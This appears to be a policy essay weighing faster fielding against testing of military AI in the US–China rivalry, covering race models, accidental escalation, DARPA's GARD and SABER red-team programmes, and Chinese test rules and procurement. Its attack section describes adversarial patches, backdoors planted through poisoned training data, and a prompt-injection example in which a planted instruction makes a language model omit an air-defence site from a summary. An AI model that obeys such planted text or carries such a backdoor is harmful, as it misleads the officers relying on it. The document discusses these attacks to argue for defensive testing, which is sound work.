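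A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if the team wins, which comes to ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

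s = μ/(e × n),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A high μ increases it, because capability then varies so much between teams that cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a few cases. The last three columns give the chance of disaster when teams know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

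| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Capability range (μ) | Know no one's | Know own only | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Going from two teams to five makes disaster more likely in all three columns, and halving enmity makes it less likely. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and if capability matters enough, having more teams makes a weak winner less likely.

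Surprisingly, the outcome in this model is always safest when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to drop its precautions. Knowing every team's capability can be worse than knowing only one's own at maximum enmity, as in the last row, but it can be better at lower enmity.

Later work suggests that result is fragile. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted the model to two states building a dangerous military technology. They dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins, since luck also matters in research. In their model, states that know each other's capabilities run less risk than states that know only their own, except when a small lead makes victory nearly certain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*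 (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. None of these results is an argument for knowing less about Chinese testing, because the models deal with information about how capable a rival is, while the dispute in Washington is about how careful China is.

Military procurement differs from the model in several ways. A race to build the first powerful AI has one prize, whereas militaries buy hundreds of systems over decades, and a country that fields a targeting program second can still use it. Unlike a disaster in the model, a failed drone rarely harms every country equally. And a military can field a system in a limited role, keep testing it and withdraw it if it fails, while the teams in the model choose their safety level only once.

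The model's assumption that safety always reduces performance is the one that fits military AI worst. Testing takes time, but it also makes a weapon more likely to work, as in the five-year example. A military that skips the tests gets its weapon sooner but may get a worse one, so officials should be less tempted to skip them than the model implies, at least if they expect to fight with the weapon.

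The finding on enmity carries over better. A state that would regard a rival's success as a catastrophe has more reason to gamble, whatever the technology. Position in the race may matter too. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind will cut corners if it is highly hostile to the leader and close enough to have a chance. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race game chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and also responded to what their opponent had just done. These results may not hold for governments, because players in a game risk little and procurement officials answer to lawyers and budget committees. If they do, warnings that the country is falling behind are more dangerous than Hegseth's claim that it leads.

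### How one side's accident could harm both

Most accidents with an untested weapon would hurt the side that fielded it, but an accident harms both sides when the other government mistakes it for an attack.

Suppose an American sea drone takes a Chinese coastguard ship for a hostile warship and sinks it. Chinese commanders know who fired but not that it was a mistake, and Washington would probably call it a mistake even if it were deliberate. If more attacks are coming, they will lose more ships by waiting, so they put their air defences on automatic. Those defences shoot down an American patrol aircraft. American commanders know their drone malfunctioned, but to them this looks like a deliberate reply. Each side has acted defensively on the information it had, and several people have had to make decisions within minutes.

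Automation on both sides would leave even less time. Scharre compares the danger to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to each other and prices collapse before anyone can intervene. He called the military version a "flash war" in the October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading, but no outside authority can halt a battle, and forces may act faster than their leaders can give orders.

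The historical evidence is suggestive at best, and neither of the following cases involved modern AI. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. His case shows that a faulty system can bring two countries close to war, and that a person with a few minutes to think can prevent that war. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries hit friendly forces, but the war had already begun and only their own side was harmed.

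Untested weapons could also make a deliberate war more likely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may each believe they would win. They are writing mainly about AI far more advanced than today's, but today's AI is already hard to count. Light testing makes it even harder to predict who would win, because a government that has not tested its own weapons does not know its own strength either.

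Even a small chance of escalation can outweigh the benefit of fielding early. In the five-year example, fielding at once while testing in parallel averted 1.2 more units of loss than testing first. Suppose an accidental war would cost each side 2,000 units. That gain disappears if fielding early raises the risk of such a war in the first year by more than six chances in 10,000. China would bear the same expected loss and get nothing for it. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so the calculation cannot show that early fielding is a mistake. It does suggest that armed systems operating close to a rival's forces need the most care.

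### Objections

Defenders of faster fielding can reply that accidents mainly harm whoever fields the system, so a military has a strong reason to test it enough. *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of AI competition, also assigns the accident risk only to the developer that ignores safety. Scharre agrees that militaries want weapons they can trust and control. This is a good reason to doubt that either side would abandon testing altogether.

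But self-interest leads a military to consider only the harm it expects to suffer itself. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if a side that skips tests causes accidents that do 0.6 of harm to itself and 0.6 to its rival, the total of 1.2 would make testing the best reply if each side counted all of it. Each side counts only its own 0.6, so both skip tests, and each ends up with 2 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.8 instead of the 3 it would get if both tested. A military also needs to know how much harm its accidents would do it before it can act on that harm, and for a new technology it learns this largely by testing. The Osprey's managers never decided that 30 deaths were acceptable, because they didn't know how many people would die.

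Another objection is that AI takes up too little of the defence budget to create this kind of pressure. Scharre told Rodriguez that AI was about 1% of Pentagon spending, again relying on a Bloomberg count that was by then a couple of years old. He said that leaders call AI their top priority, but the budget shows that their top priority is the F-35. The share may have risen since, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that militaries moved money into autonomous systems after drones proved decisive in Ukraine. But a budget share can only show whether there is an arms race in Wallace's sense, not whether programmes are cutting tests. Skipping a trial saves money even in a small programme, and one badly tested drone in the wrong place could cause an incident.

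The hardest objection to answer is that China may skip testing even if the United States keeps testing. In the stag hunt, a side that tests while its rival skips testing gets a payoff of 1, the worst result in the table. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic and that holding back makes the rival less likely to race, because the rival has less to fear.

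That reply works better for restraint that a rival can see. China can count American drones, but it can't easily tell whether they passed 30 trials or 3,000, so careful testing in secret will not reassure it. States might address this by disclosing how they test, but it is uncertain how much they could safely reveal and whether China would believe it. The stag hunt may also understate the payoff from testing alone. A military that tests still fields its weapons, only later, and a rival that skipped its tests may have weapons that don't work. If testing against a rival that skips is worth 1.5 instead of 1, the United States should test whenever it thinks China is more than one-third likely to do the same. If it is worth more than 2, the United States should test even if it is certain that China will not.

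## The case for testing more because a rival will attack the system

Untested weapons can fail by accident, and in a war with China, Chinese engineers would also try to make American AI fail. Some analysts therefore see the rivalry as a reason to test more. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes Chinese plans to mislead an enemy's AI and concludes that the American response must begin with rigorous testing, including attacks by friendly specialists. This argument does not depend on how China tests its own weapons, because a military can be careless with its own drones and still be good at fooling an enemy's.

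### Failures by chance and failures on purpose

Suppose a drone's program mistakes a tank for a lorry whenever mud forms a certain pattern across the turret, which happens to one tank in 10,000. Testing the drone 300 times would miss the flaw 97% of the time. In ordinary use, missing it would hardly matter, because drones that examined 1,000 tanks would have only about a 10% chance of misreading even one.

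If Chinese engineers discover the pattern, they can paint it on every tank, and the drones will misread all 1,000. Even if they have only a 10% chance of discovering it, the expected number of misread tanks is 100. That is a thousand times the number expected if the pattern appeared only by chance, so finding and fixing the flaw is worth about a thousand times as much against such an opponent.

The 1% bound from 300 clean trials assumes that future cases are random draws from the test conditions, so it does not apply when an opponent chooses the cases. A good score in normal conditions gives a commander very little evidence of how a system will perform on a contested battlefield. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) goes further and concludes that validating a model only in normal conditions provides no evidence of how it will behave against an active adversary.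 That is slightly too strong, because a model that fails in normal conditions is unlikely to do better under attack.

Testers can search for flaws the way an opponent would. With random trials, they would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding the muddy-turret flaw. But suppose the pattern has four features with ten possible settings each, which makes 10,000 combinations, and the program's confidence drops a little whenever one feature is right. A searcher can then try all ten settings of one feature, keep the best and move on to the next, which takes at most 40 tries. Real programs are seldom this easy to search, but both sides can use the method, and testers usually have better access to the program.

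The damage also depends on how soon operators notice the errors. If they realise something is wrong after 20 misread tanks and go back to checking the pictures themselves, the expected number of errors falls from 100 to 2, which is still 20 times the number expected from chance alone.

### Five kinds of attack and the tests for them

An opponent can change what the sensors see by using decoys or altering the appearance of objects. Matt Turek, a senior official at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, said in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) that a specially designed sticker might make a program overlook a tank or label it a school bus. In an older example from DARPA (2019), a self-driving car's program read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, although a human driver would have understood the sign. To find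 such weaknesses, testers need real vehicles outdoors and an opposing team that is free to repaint, cover and imitate them. Tests on computer images are quicker, but a pattern that fools a program in a clean picture may not fool it through dust at two kilometres.

Attackers can also corrupt the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the program ignore, for example, any vehicle with a certain mark. The program then passes ordinary tests because the mark does not appear in them. A few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to compromise a large model. If 250 images in a million are poisoned, an inspector who looks at 1,000 of them at random has a 22% chance of seeing one, and may not recognise it.

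Testers have a better chance of finding poisoned data if they trace where the data came from, retrain the program without doubtful batches and compare the results. They can also plant poisoned examples themselves to see whether the developers' checks catch them. These methods are still immature. The US Army is still asking companies for ways to certify AI software whose behaviour nobody can trace to a written requirement, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance to counter data*. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends government-led attack exercises at AI companies but leaves open how a team could rehearse poisoning the huge data sets used in the first stage of training language models.

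A compromised supplier could deliver an altered program, or an intruder could alter the program on its way to the drone. Laboratory tests cannot reveal changes made afterwards, but testers can compare the copy on the drone with the one they tested. A friendly team can also play the part of the compromised supplier. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages a DARPA programme on attacks against military AI, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people concentrate too much on the model, when sensors, data links and the development process are also vulnerable. Few teams can attack all of these. *AI Integrity* points out that network-security teams typically lack expertise in machine learning, while machine-learning specialists may not know how a hostile state operates.

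An opponent that cannot steal a model may still be able to copy its behaviour through distillation, which means training a cheap model on the answers of a better one. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that produced similar instruction-following abilities for $600. Elbaum worries mainly that Chinese firms are catching up by copying the commercial models on which Pentagon systems rely. But a copy also lets attackers practise in private, because an input that fools one model often fools another that behaves like it. Testers can build their own copy from outputs that an outsider could see, search for inputs that fool it, and count how many also fool the original.

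Language models are also vulnerable because they receive both instructions and information as text. In an attack called prompt injection, an opponent could plant an instruction in a document to leave an air-defence site out of any summary, and a model that reads the document might follow it. Testers can put such instructions into the reports and web pages that a model reads during an exercise, then check whether its summary changes and whether the officers who use the summary notice.

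Testers can now automate much of the search for attacks. *RedPhys* (2026) applied 12 attack methods to 832 questions about pictured scenes, covering tasks such as driving and grasping objects. The resulting 9,984 cases were run on 13 AI models, including Google's Gemini-3-Flash, for a total of 129,792 evaluations. These tests used only images and text, with no physical vehicles, so they can suggest which attacks to try in outdoor trials but cannot replace those trials.

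### Chinese work on counter-AI

The best-documented Chinese work on counter-AI consists of published articles and studies. Defense One reports that *PLA Daily*, the People's Liberation Army's newspaper, has urged simultaneous attacks on an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data include false sensor signals and corrupted examples, attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to confuse them, and attacks on computing power range from missile strikes on data centres to floods of electromagnetic noise. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists data pollution and backdoors among possible techniques. Another study that year was defensive and proposed a way for underwater drones attacking a ship to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys.

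Chinese companies sell equipment that would suit these plans. Huaqin Technology markets camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors, and JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. A Chinese unit could buy these products, but their availability doesn't show whether they would fool an American program. Armies also used nets and dummy vehicles long before AI. RealAI sells software that automatically generates inputs to fool a model and measures how well the model resists them. Defense One argues that attackers can also learn from such defensive tools, which is plausible, though the same is true of American ones.

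Exercises provide the nearest thing to evidence of fielded capability. At the Zhurihe training ground, one side in a PLA exercise set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of real units. This fooled its opponent's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and the opponent's guns revealed their own positions by firing at the decoys. Exercise controllers ruled that the opponent had lost more than half its firing units. In August 2023, a Chinese air force drone regiment mixed real and false targets in its training.

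Chinese units evidently practise deceiving AI-assisted targeting, but the targeting system at Zhurihe was also Chinese. An American one might have done better or worse. Defense One gives no example of the PLA fooling an American system or corrupting its data. Both sides would probably keep any such success secret, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that it has not happened.

Purchasing records show that the PLA is also preparing to face deception. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for programs to recognise camouflaged personnel, and others were for ways to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter. The PLA may not yet have what it requested. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reports that Chinese experts have worries of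 their own about network security and trustworthy AI.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA's main early programme against such attacks was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD, which it announced in 2019. Defences at the time protected against specific attacks defined in advance, while GARD sought defences against broad categories of attack. Its researchers, from organisations including IBM, MITRE and Google, built a virtual testbed called Armory, where a researcher can test a defence against known attacks and then change the scenario to see whether it still works (DARPA, 2021). They also released a software toolbox and a set of images for studying printed patches in real scenes.

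The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. DARPA gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Turek called GARD's defences state of the art, but DARPA's summary of the programme, *GARD*, lists the tools and gives no figure for how many attacks the defences stop. GARD gave testers better equipment, but it is unclear how much safer it made any military system.

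The successor programme, SABER, tests attacks outside the laboratory. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) told prospective bidders that the Department of Defense had no adequate tools or test grounds for such work, and that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings. This gap weakens confident claims on either side. Most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the AI program (DARPA, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*, 2025). An attacker on the battlefield may do much worse, or may do better by combining a false signal with jamming and a network intrusion.

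In SABER, a red team attacks existing machines that blue teams supply. The 24-month plan allots four months to preparation, nine to attacking a self-driving ground vehicle, nine to attacking a drone, and the rest to writing up the lessons. Each nine-month series has experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The red team tries to reduce the vehicle's average speed and to make the drone fail in scouting or strike missions.

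According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a set of answers to bidders' questions, the blue teams give the attackers details of their machines at the start and again once the exercises are planned. The results may therefore overstate the danger from an enemy that knows little about the machines, though not from one that has stolen the designs.

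DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1/(θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C).

For the ground vehicle, P is its speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to 1. The target is to raise R 10% above its starting value in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

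Suppose the vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and the attack cuts that to 10, so P is 0.5. If T and C are also 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is 2. The red team could raise R by 40%, to 2.8, by slowing the vehicle to about 1.4 km/h without changing the attack's time or cost. It could also leave the speed at 10 km/h and cut T and C to about 0.29 each. The first change would make the attack far more damaging, while the second would let more opponents carry it out. A commander deciding whether to use the vehicle would need to see P, T and C separately.

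DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER results. It was still awarding contracts this year, including $3.9 million to BAE Systems in February, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and $4 million over two years to the software company Kitware, which announced the award in May (Kitware, 2026). If the 24 months began between those announcements, the drone exercises will end between December 2027 and March 2028. DARPA's *SABER* describes the targets as systems that the military could deploy within one to three years, so units may have some of them before the results arrive.

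### Unknown attacks, quick repairs and older weapons

Advocates of faster fielding can reply that no test covers an attack nobody has thought of. GARD's history supports them, because defences kept failing against attacks they were not built for. Testers also cannot conclude from 300 failed attacks that at most 1% of future attacks will succeed, since the next attacker may be cleverer.

Attack testing can still show how much time, money and inside knowledge the known attacks require. It can also show what happens after an attack succeeds, which is useful even against new attacks. A drone that returns home when its confidence score drops is safer than one that attacks the wrong vehicle, whatever attack caused the problem. Testers can simulate a successful attack by feeding the drone false answers, then see how long the crew takes to notice and whether the backup works.

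A second reply is that quick repairs protect better than long trials. Suppose an opponent needs 90 days on average to find a usable flaw, the military needs another 90 to repair it, and then the search begins again. The drone is exposed during each repair, or 50% of the time. If longer trials remove the easy flaws and double the opponent's search time to 180 days, exposure falls to about 33%. If the military skips the longer trials but repairs flaws in 10 days, exposure falls to 10%. Doing both reduces it to about 5%.

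Quick repair does better under these invented numbers, and expert advice tends to support it. Elbaum wants models refined rapidly with automated safety checks, and the National Academies committee favoured cycles of testing and retraining. But the 10 days for repair cannot start until someone notices the attack, and a drone that overlooks a tank does not report the mistake. Crews who have seen similar attacks in tests have a better chance of recognising one. Retesting after each repair also takes time, because the committee wanted testers to try a retrained model under both the earlier conditions and the newly observed ones.

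Using varied systems could also help. If an opponent has a 10% chance of finding a way to fool each of two programs, and those chances are independent, the chance of fooling both is 1%. If both programs come from the same commercial model or learned from the same images, one trick may work on both, and the chance could be close to 10%. Elbaum describes the Pentagon's most advanced systems as dependent on models from a few companies, so systems with different brand names may share weaknesses. Testers can check for this by taking every attack that works on one program and trying it on the others.

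The reply about older weapons is harder to dismiss, because troops waiting for a new system to be tested keep using equipment that an opponent can also deceive. Suppose decoys draw 40% of a unit's shots with its present equipment and 25% with an untested AI system. Another year of work might bring the AI down to 15%, but the unit would spend that year at 40%. Fielding the flawed system now would be better, at least if its other failures are no worse. Advocates of long trials often omit this comparison, which testers can make by running the old and new systems against the same decoys. Testers should also check whether the errors come all at once. A trick that fools one human analyst may not fool the next, but a thousand drones with the same program will probably all make the same mistake.

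These replies are reasons not to require one long trial before any unit receives the system. They leave a good case for a short attack by an independent team before fielding, on the whole system with its ordinary crew, and for further attacks as long as the system is in use. The CNAS paper also recommends deliberate attacks on data and models, along with independent red teams. As a rough guide to timing, SABER schedules the first experiment one month into each series, although preparation takes longer. Testers can save each successful attack and repeat it automatically on every update, which may take only hours in simulation. Attacks that need real vehicles and weather will take longer, but they are the ones most worth waiting for if a weapon selects its own targets.

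## How China and Russia test military AI

The case for faster fielding assumes that China will test its military AI less than the United States does. In the stag hunt, the right American choice depends on whether that is true. Outsiders can learn the outline of China's test system and what kinds of AI the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has tried to buy. They have far less evidence of how carefully the PLA tested any particular system, because it does not routinely publish results.

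### China's rules for testing weapons

China tests military equipment under the Regulations on the Test and Appraisal of Military Equipment, in force since 10 February 2022. Xi Jinping issued them as chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022) calls them the fundamental rule for this work. They are meant to improve weapons that China develops itself, according to Grevatt (2022) of the defence publisher Janes. The full text does not appear to be public, so outsiders don't know how many trials the regulations require or who can grant a waiver.

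The official Chinese summary lists five linked steps. A new drone would start with performance testing, which is close to American developmental testing, and officials would then decide whether the design was good enough to continue. It would next go through operational testing, and officials would decide whether to accept it into service. The fifth step, in-service assessment, would continue once units had the drone. Chinese engineers have looked for ways to collect data for this last step from a unit's normal activities, so that it needs fewer separate trials.

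This is much like the American sequence, and Chinese specialists have studied foreign practice closely. Wang (2019), in *国外电子战装备作战试验的发展及启示*, a paper on how other countries test electronic-warfare equipment, defined operational testing as an assessment of whether equipment can do its job in near-combat conditions and against opposition. The Pentagon's definition is similar. Wang, who worked in a PLA unit, also wanted better test regulations, management, facilities and staff. The 2022 regulations may have closed some of these gaps.

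The commission's Equipment Development Department oversees procurement and testing. Chan's *China's military 'gets final say on weapons' with new combat-readiness rules* quotes Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, as saying the main purpose of the 2022 regulations was to "let the PLA make the final decision" on weapons, because it is the customer. Zhou also said the PLA could now take part in developing new weapons.

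The first change makes testing more independent of the manufacturer, but the second could make it less independent, since an officer who helped design a drone has a reason to want it to pass. No outside body seems to check the PLA's judgement. In the United States, a test office outside the military services reports to Congress, and journalists can publish embarrassing results. A Chinese tester who finds a serious fault can report it only to superiors, who may have promised the weapon by a certain date.

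China also has rules for checking each delivery. A regulation on supervising procurement contracts took effect on 20 March 2022, according to CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment procurement contracts* (2022). The CMC Equipment Development Department's *装备检验验收要求* ("Requirements for equipment inspection and acceptance", 2023) is a military standard for how the military's representatives inspect new and repaired equipment. It replaced five older standards, some from the 1990s, and no longer covers inspections that the representatives delegate to others. The PLA may have stopped delegating inspections, or another document may now cover them.

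Acceptance inspection checks whether a delivered item matches the approved design, so it would catch a drone with a cracked lens or the wrong computer. But every drone carries the same program, so inspecting a thousand of them reveals nothing new about whether the program can tell a tank from a tractor, which only the earlier performance and operational tests can show.

Xi has since also revised the rules on equipment research. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) reports that the new rules, in force since March 2025, cover quality control and acceptance procedures and call for high quality, efficiency and low costs. Officials will sometimes have to choose among these goals, as American programme managers do, and the published summary doesn't indicate which takes priority.

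### Standards for AI

The PLA has no known public standard for testing AI, though it may have classified ones. Chinese specialists saw the need for such standards by 2020. Xu (2020), in *Research on the standard system framework of intelligent weaponry*, proposed a framework of standards for AI-enabled weapons on behalf of a large state-owned electronics company. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2020), at the Air Force Engineering University, warned in *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test* that drone swarms go well beyond what traditional testing can handle.

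The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a learned society, published several relevant standards in autumn 2025. The closest to a test standard for military AI is *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025), which lays out a process for checking unmanned systems that sense, decide and act together. Such standards are voluntary in China unless a contract or regulation requires them, so they show that Chinese engineers are working on how to test military AI, but not that PLA drones have to meet them.

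Two other CICC standards are easy to misread. *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) covers how dependably a system works. *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) covers how easily engineers can detect and locate a system's faults, so a drone could meet that standard and still go into service after very few tests.

The PLA is also trying to test faster. In *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare* (2024), Zhong, Zhang and Wu, who belong to a PLA unit, built digital models of a weapon, the terrain and the surroundings, then used them to design, run and assess an operational test. They found this quicker and cheaper than trials with real equipment. They recognised that a model may be wrong and checked theirs through repeated rounds of modelling, testing and verification. The Pentagon also uses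 simulation, and the paper's single case doesn't show whether the PLA uses the savings to run more trials or to skip live ones. An American advocate of speed therefore couldn't use it as proof that China is cutting live trials.

### What the PLA asked companies to build

The best public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from the PLA's procurement documents. Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used keywords and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to select more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024 out of a larger set. The model also translated the notices into English. The researchers then read a large share of the documents themselves, checked a sample of the translations, and consulted the Chinese text of the documents they analysed.

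The PLA's procurement notices focused on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. The PLA wanted software to combine data from satellites, drones and ships, to find submarines from faint sounds, and to predict political unrest from news and social media. In one notice, it sought simultaneous control of more than 80 aircraft at distances of over 200 miles. Many notices were for tools to help commanders make decisions, partly because the PLA doubts its own officers' judgement. Testing these tools with ordinary users is especially important because officers whom the PLA doesn't trust to plan an attack may not notice when the software proposes a bad plan.

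Many notices required delivery within three to six months of signing a contract. The CSET researchers think the PLA is experimenting widely to find out what works, and they urge Washington to reform its own procurement and experiment quickly too. The deadlines alone don't show that the PLA fields poorly tested systems, though an advocate of faster fielding might argue that nobody can test a military AI system properly in three months. Most of the budgets were small, the set contained no major weapons, and short prototype contracts are ordinary in the United States too. The study also doesn't show how much testing followed delivery.

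The deadlines are weak evidence of how carefully China tests, so they should change a decision only if it was already close. To use invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks China is 60% likely to test carefully. Suppose also that a military would set deadlines like these 80% of the time if it tested lightly, and 60% of the time if it tested carefully, because careful militaries buy prototypes too. After reading the notices, the analyst should think careful testing about 53% likely (0.36/(0.36 + 0.32)), which is still above the 50% needed for testing to be the better choice in the stag hunt. An analyst who started at 55% would end at 48%, just below that threshold.

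A few notices contain performance targets. For security cameras, the PLA asked for an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, and for up to 97% accuracy in identifying a face turned 60 degrees to the side. By the rule for clean trials, a supplier would need to identify about 100 faces without a mistake to support the 97% figure, and to run about 30 million clean trials to support the capture-rate target. A computer could run 30 million trials on stored images fairly quickly, but the result would hold only for conditions like those in the images. The study gives no general account of who would run such checks or on what data.

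A procurement notice also comes very early in a system's life. The PLA may cancel the purchase, the supplier may deliver something that doesn't work, and even a good prototype may never reach ordinary units. In a made-up example, if 60% of notices led to a contract, half of the contracts to a working product, and 40% of those products to regular use, only 12% of notices would end in a fielded system. Nobody outside China knows the real rates. The researchers caution that the notices do not show which systems the PLA adopted or how well they performed in tests.

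The set also leaves out classified purchases, where the most advanced weapons are likely to be. It mixes early statements of intent with formal tenders, so one project may appear more than once. The documents are no longer online, and the study does not cite them individually because they are sensitive, so its examples are hard for others to check.

### A 2027 deadline and a corruption purge

The Pentagon's annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), published that December, concludes that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. That is a reason to expect haste, since a fixed date puts pressure on testers, as the Osprey's managers found. The Pentagon also describes China as accelerating its work on military AI. The report's passage on language models, which appears in DefenseScoop's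 *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), says that Chinese models narrowed the American lead in 2024 and that the PLA can draw on commercial advances. The passage covers what the PLA might do with AI, such as writing code for cyberattacks, but not how the PLA would test it.

Corruption is a stronger reason to doubt that Chinese officers follow their own test rules. Li Shangfu ran the Equipment Development Department from 2017 to 2022 and then became defence minister. In July 2023, the department publicly asked for tips about misconduct in equipment bidding dating back to October 2017. Li lost his post as minister in October 2023, and the Communist Party expelled him for bribery in 2024. The department is also responsible for testing, so suppliers could have bribed officials for test results as well as for contracts. However, the public charges against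 Li included nothing about falsified tests.

In January 2024, Bloomberg reported American intelligence findings that some Chinese missiles contained water instead of fuel and that some silo lids did not work properly. If this is right, inspectors missed or ignored faults that a simple check would have revealed. But the claim came from unnamed officials, and it concerns production and upkeep rather than the testing of new designs.

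Cheating would be harder to detect in an AI program than in a missile. An official could give a company the images reserved for testing its drone, and the company could train the drone's program on them so that it scored perfectly. Nobody who inspected the drone later would find anything wrong, but it would perform worse in war than its test score suggested.

The purge has continued since then. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025) lists widespread removals of generals and admirals among the Pentagon's findings, along with the sinking of a new vessel at its pier. Yet Erickson (2026) stresses in *Latest Pentagon Report* that China kept making progress towards its 2027 goals despite the upheaval. The purge could encourage careful testing, because an officer who approves a faulty weapon now risks prison, but it could also discourage officers from reporting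 that a favoured weapon has failed, since they may fear for their careers.

### China's accident record

In the 2023 essay *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security, argued more broadly that Beijing's lax attitude to technological hazards and its poor record in crises made a serious AI accident in China more likely. They expected the habits that led to past disasters to also shape how the country develops AI.

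A train crash near Wenzhou in 2011 fits their argument well. It killed 40 people on a high-speed network that China had built quickly. The government's own inquiry blamed badly designed signalling equipment and poor safety checks before the equipment went into use. The crash is more relevant to military AI than most industrial accidents because officials had put a complex control system into service without adequate testing.

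But the Chinese government did respond to the failure, punishing dozens of officials and ordering trains to run more slowly. Chinese airlines are a better counterexample, because after a series of crashes in earlier decades they went more than 11 years, from 2010 to 2022, without a fatal airliner accident. China can evidently enforce high safety standards when its leaders make safety a priority, so its record in one industry is a poor guide to its record in another.

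The argument also requires comparing Chinese testing with American testing. Outsiders know about the Osprey's crashes and skipped tests because American institutions made them public. A similar Chinese programme might have stayed secret, so counting known accidents could make China look safer than it is. The PLA could also seem more reckless than it is if it is judged by China's factories and railways.

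Analysts can't infer much from the PLA's secrecy about how much it tests, because a military has good reason to hide both test results and a lack of testing from an enemy. But secrecy does make errors harder to correct, since a parliamentary committee or reporter is unlikely to find out if a Chinese general exaggerates a weapon's reliability.

### Central control and the lack of recent combat

China's political system gives some reasons to expect caution. The party insists on controlling the armed forces, and a weapon that attacks the wrong ship could start a war that the party's leaders did not choose. They can require every service to follow the same test stages, and the 2022 regulations suggest that they want to. But they can also cancel tests. If Xi wanted a drone ready for 2027, it might go through the five steps very quickly, and the published rules do not show what would prevent that.

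The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has little combat data of its own with which to train AI or check test results. The Pentagon expects this inexperience to make it somewhat harder for the PLA to use cyber capabilities, and the PLA could have similar trouble with AI. But inexperience does not show whether the PLA tests lightly. A military that knows it lacks experience might run more exercises to compensate, or it might not realise how unrealistic its exercises are.

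China can fill part of the gap. The PLA trains at sites built to resemble places in Taiwan, and the Department of War says the PLA has moved quickly to apply what it has observed of autonomous systems in Ukraine. Taiwan detected about 2,771 Chinese military aircraft in its air defence identification zone in 2024 up to late November, compared with about 1,703 in all of 2023. Aircraft on such flights can record real radar signals, ships and weather where a war would probably take place, but not how the other side would behave once fighting started.

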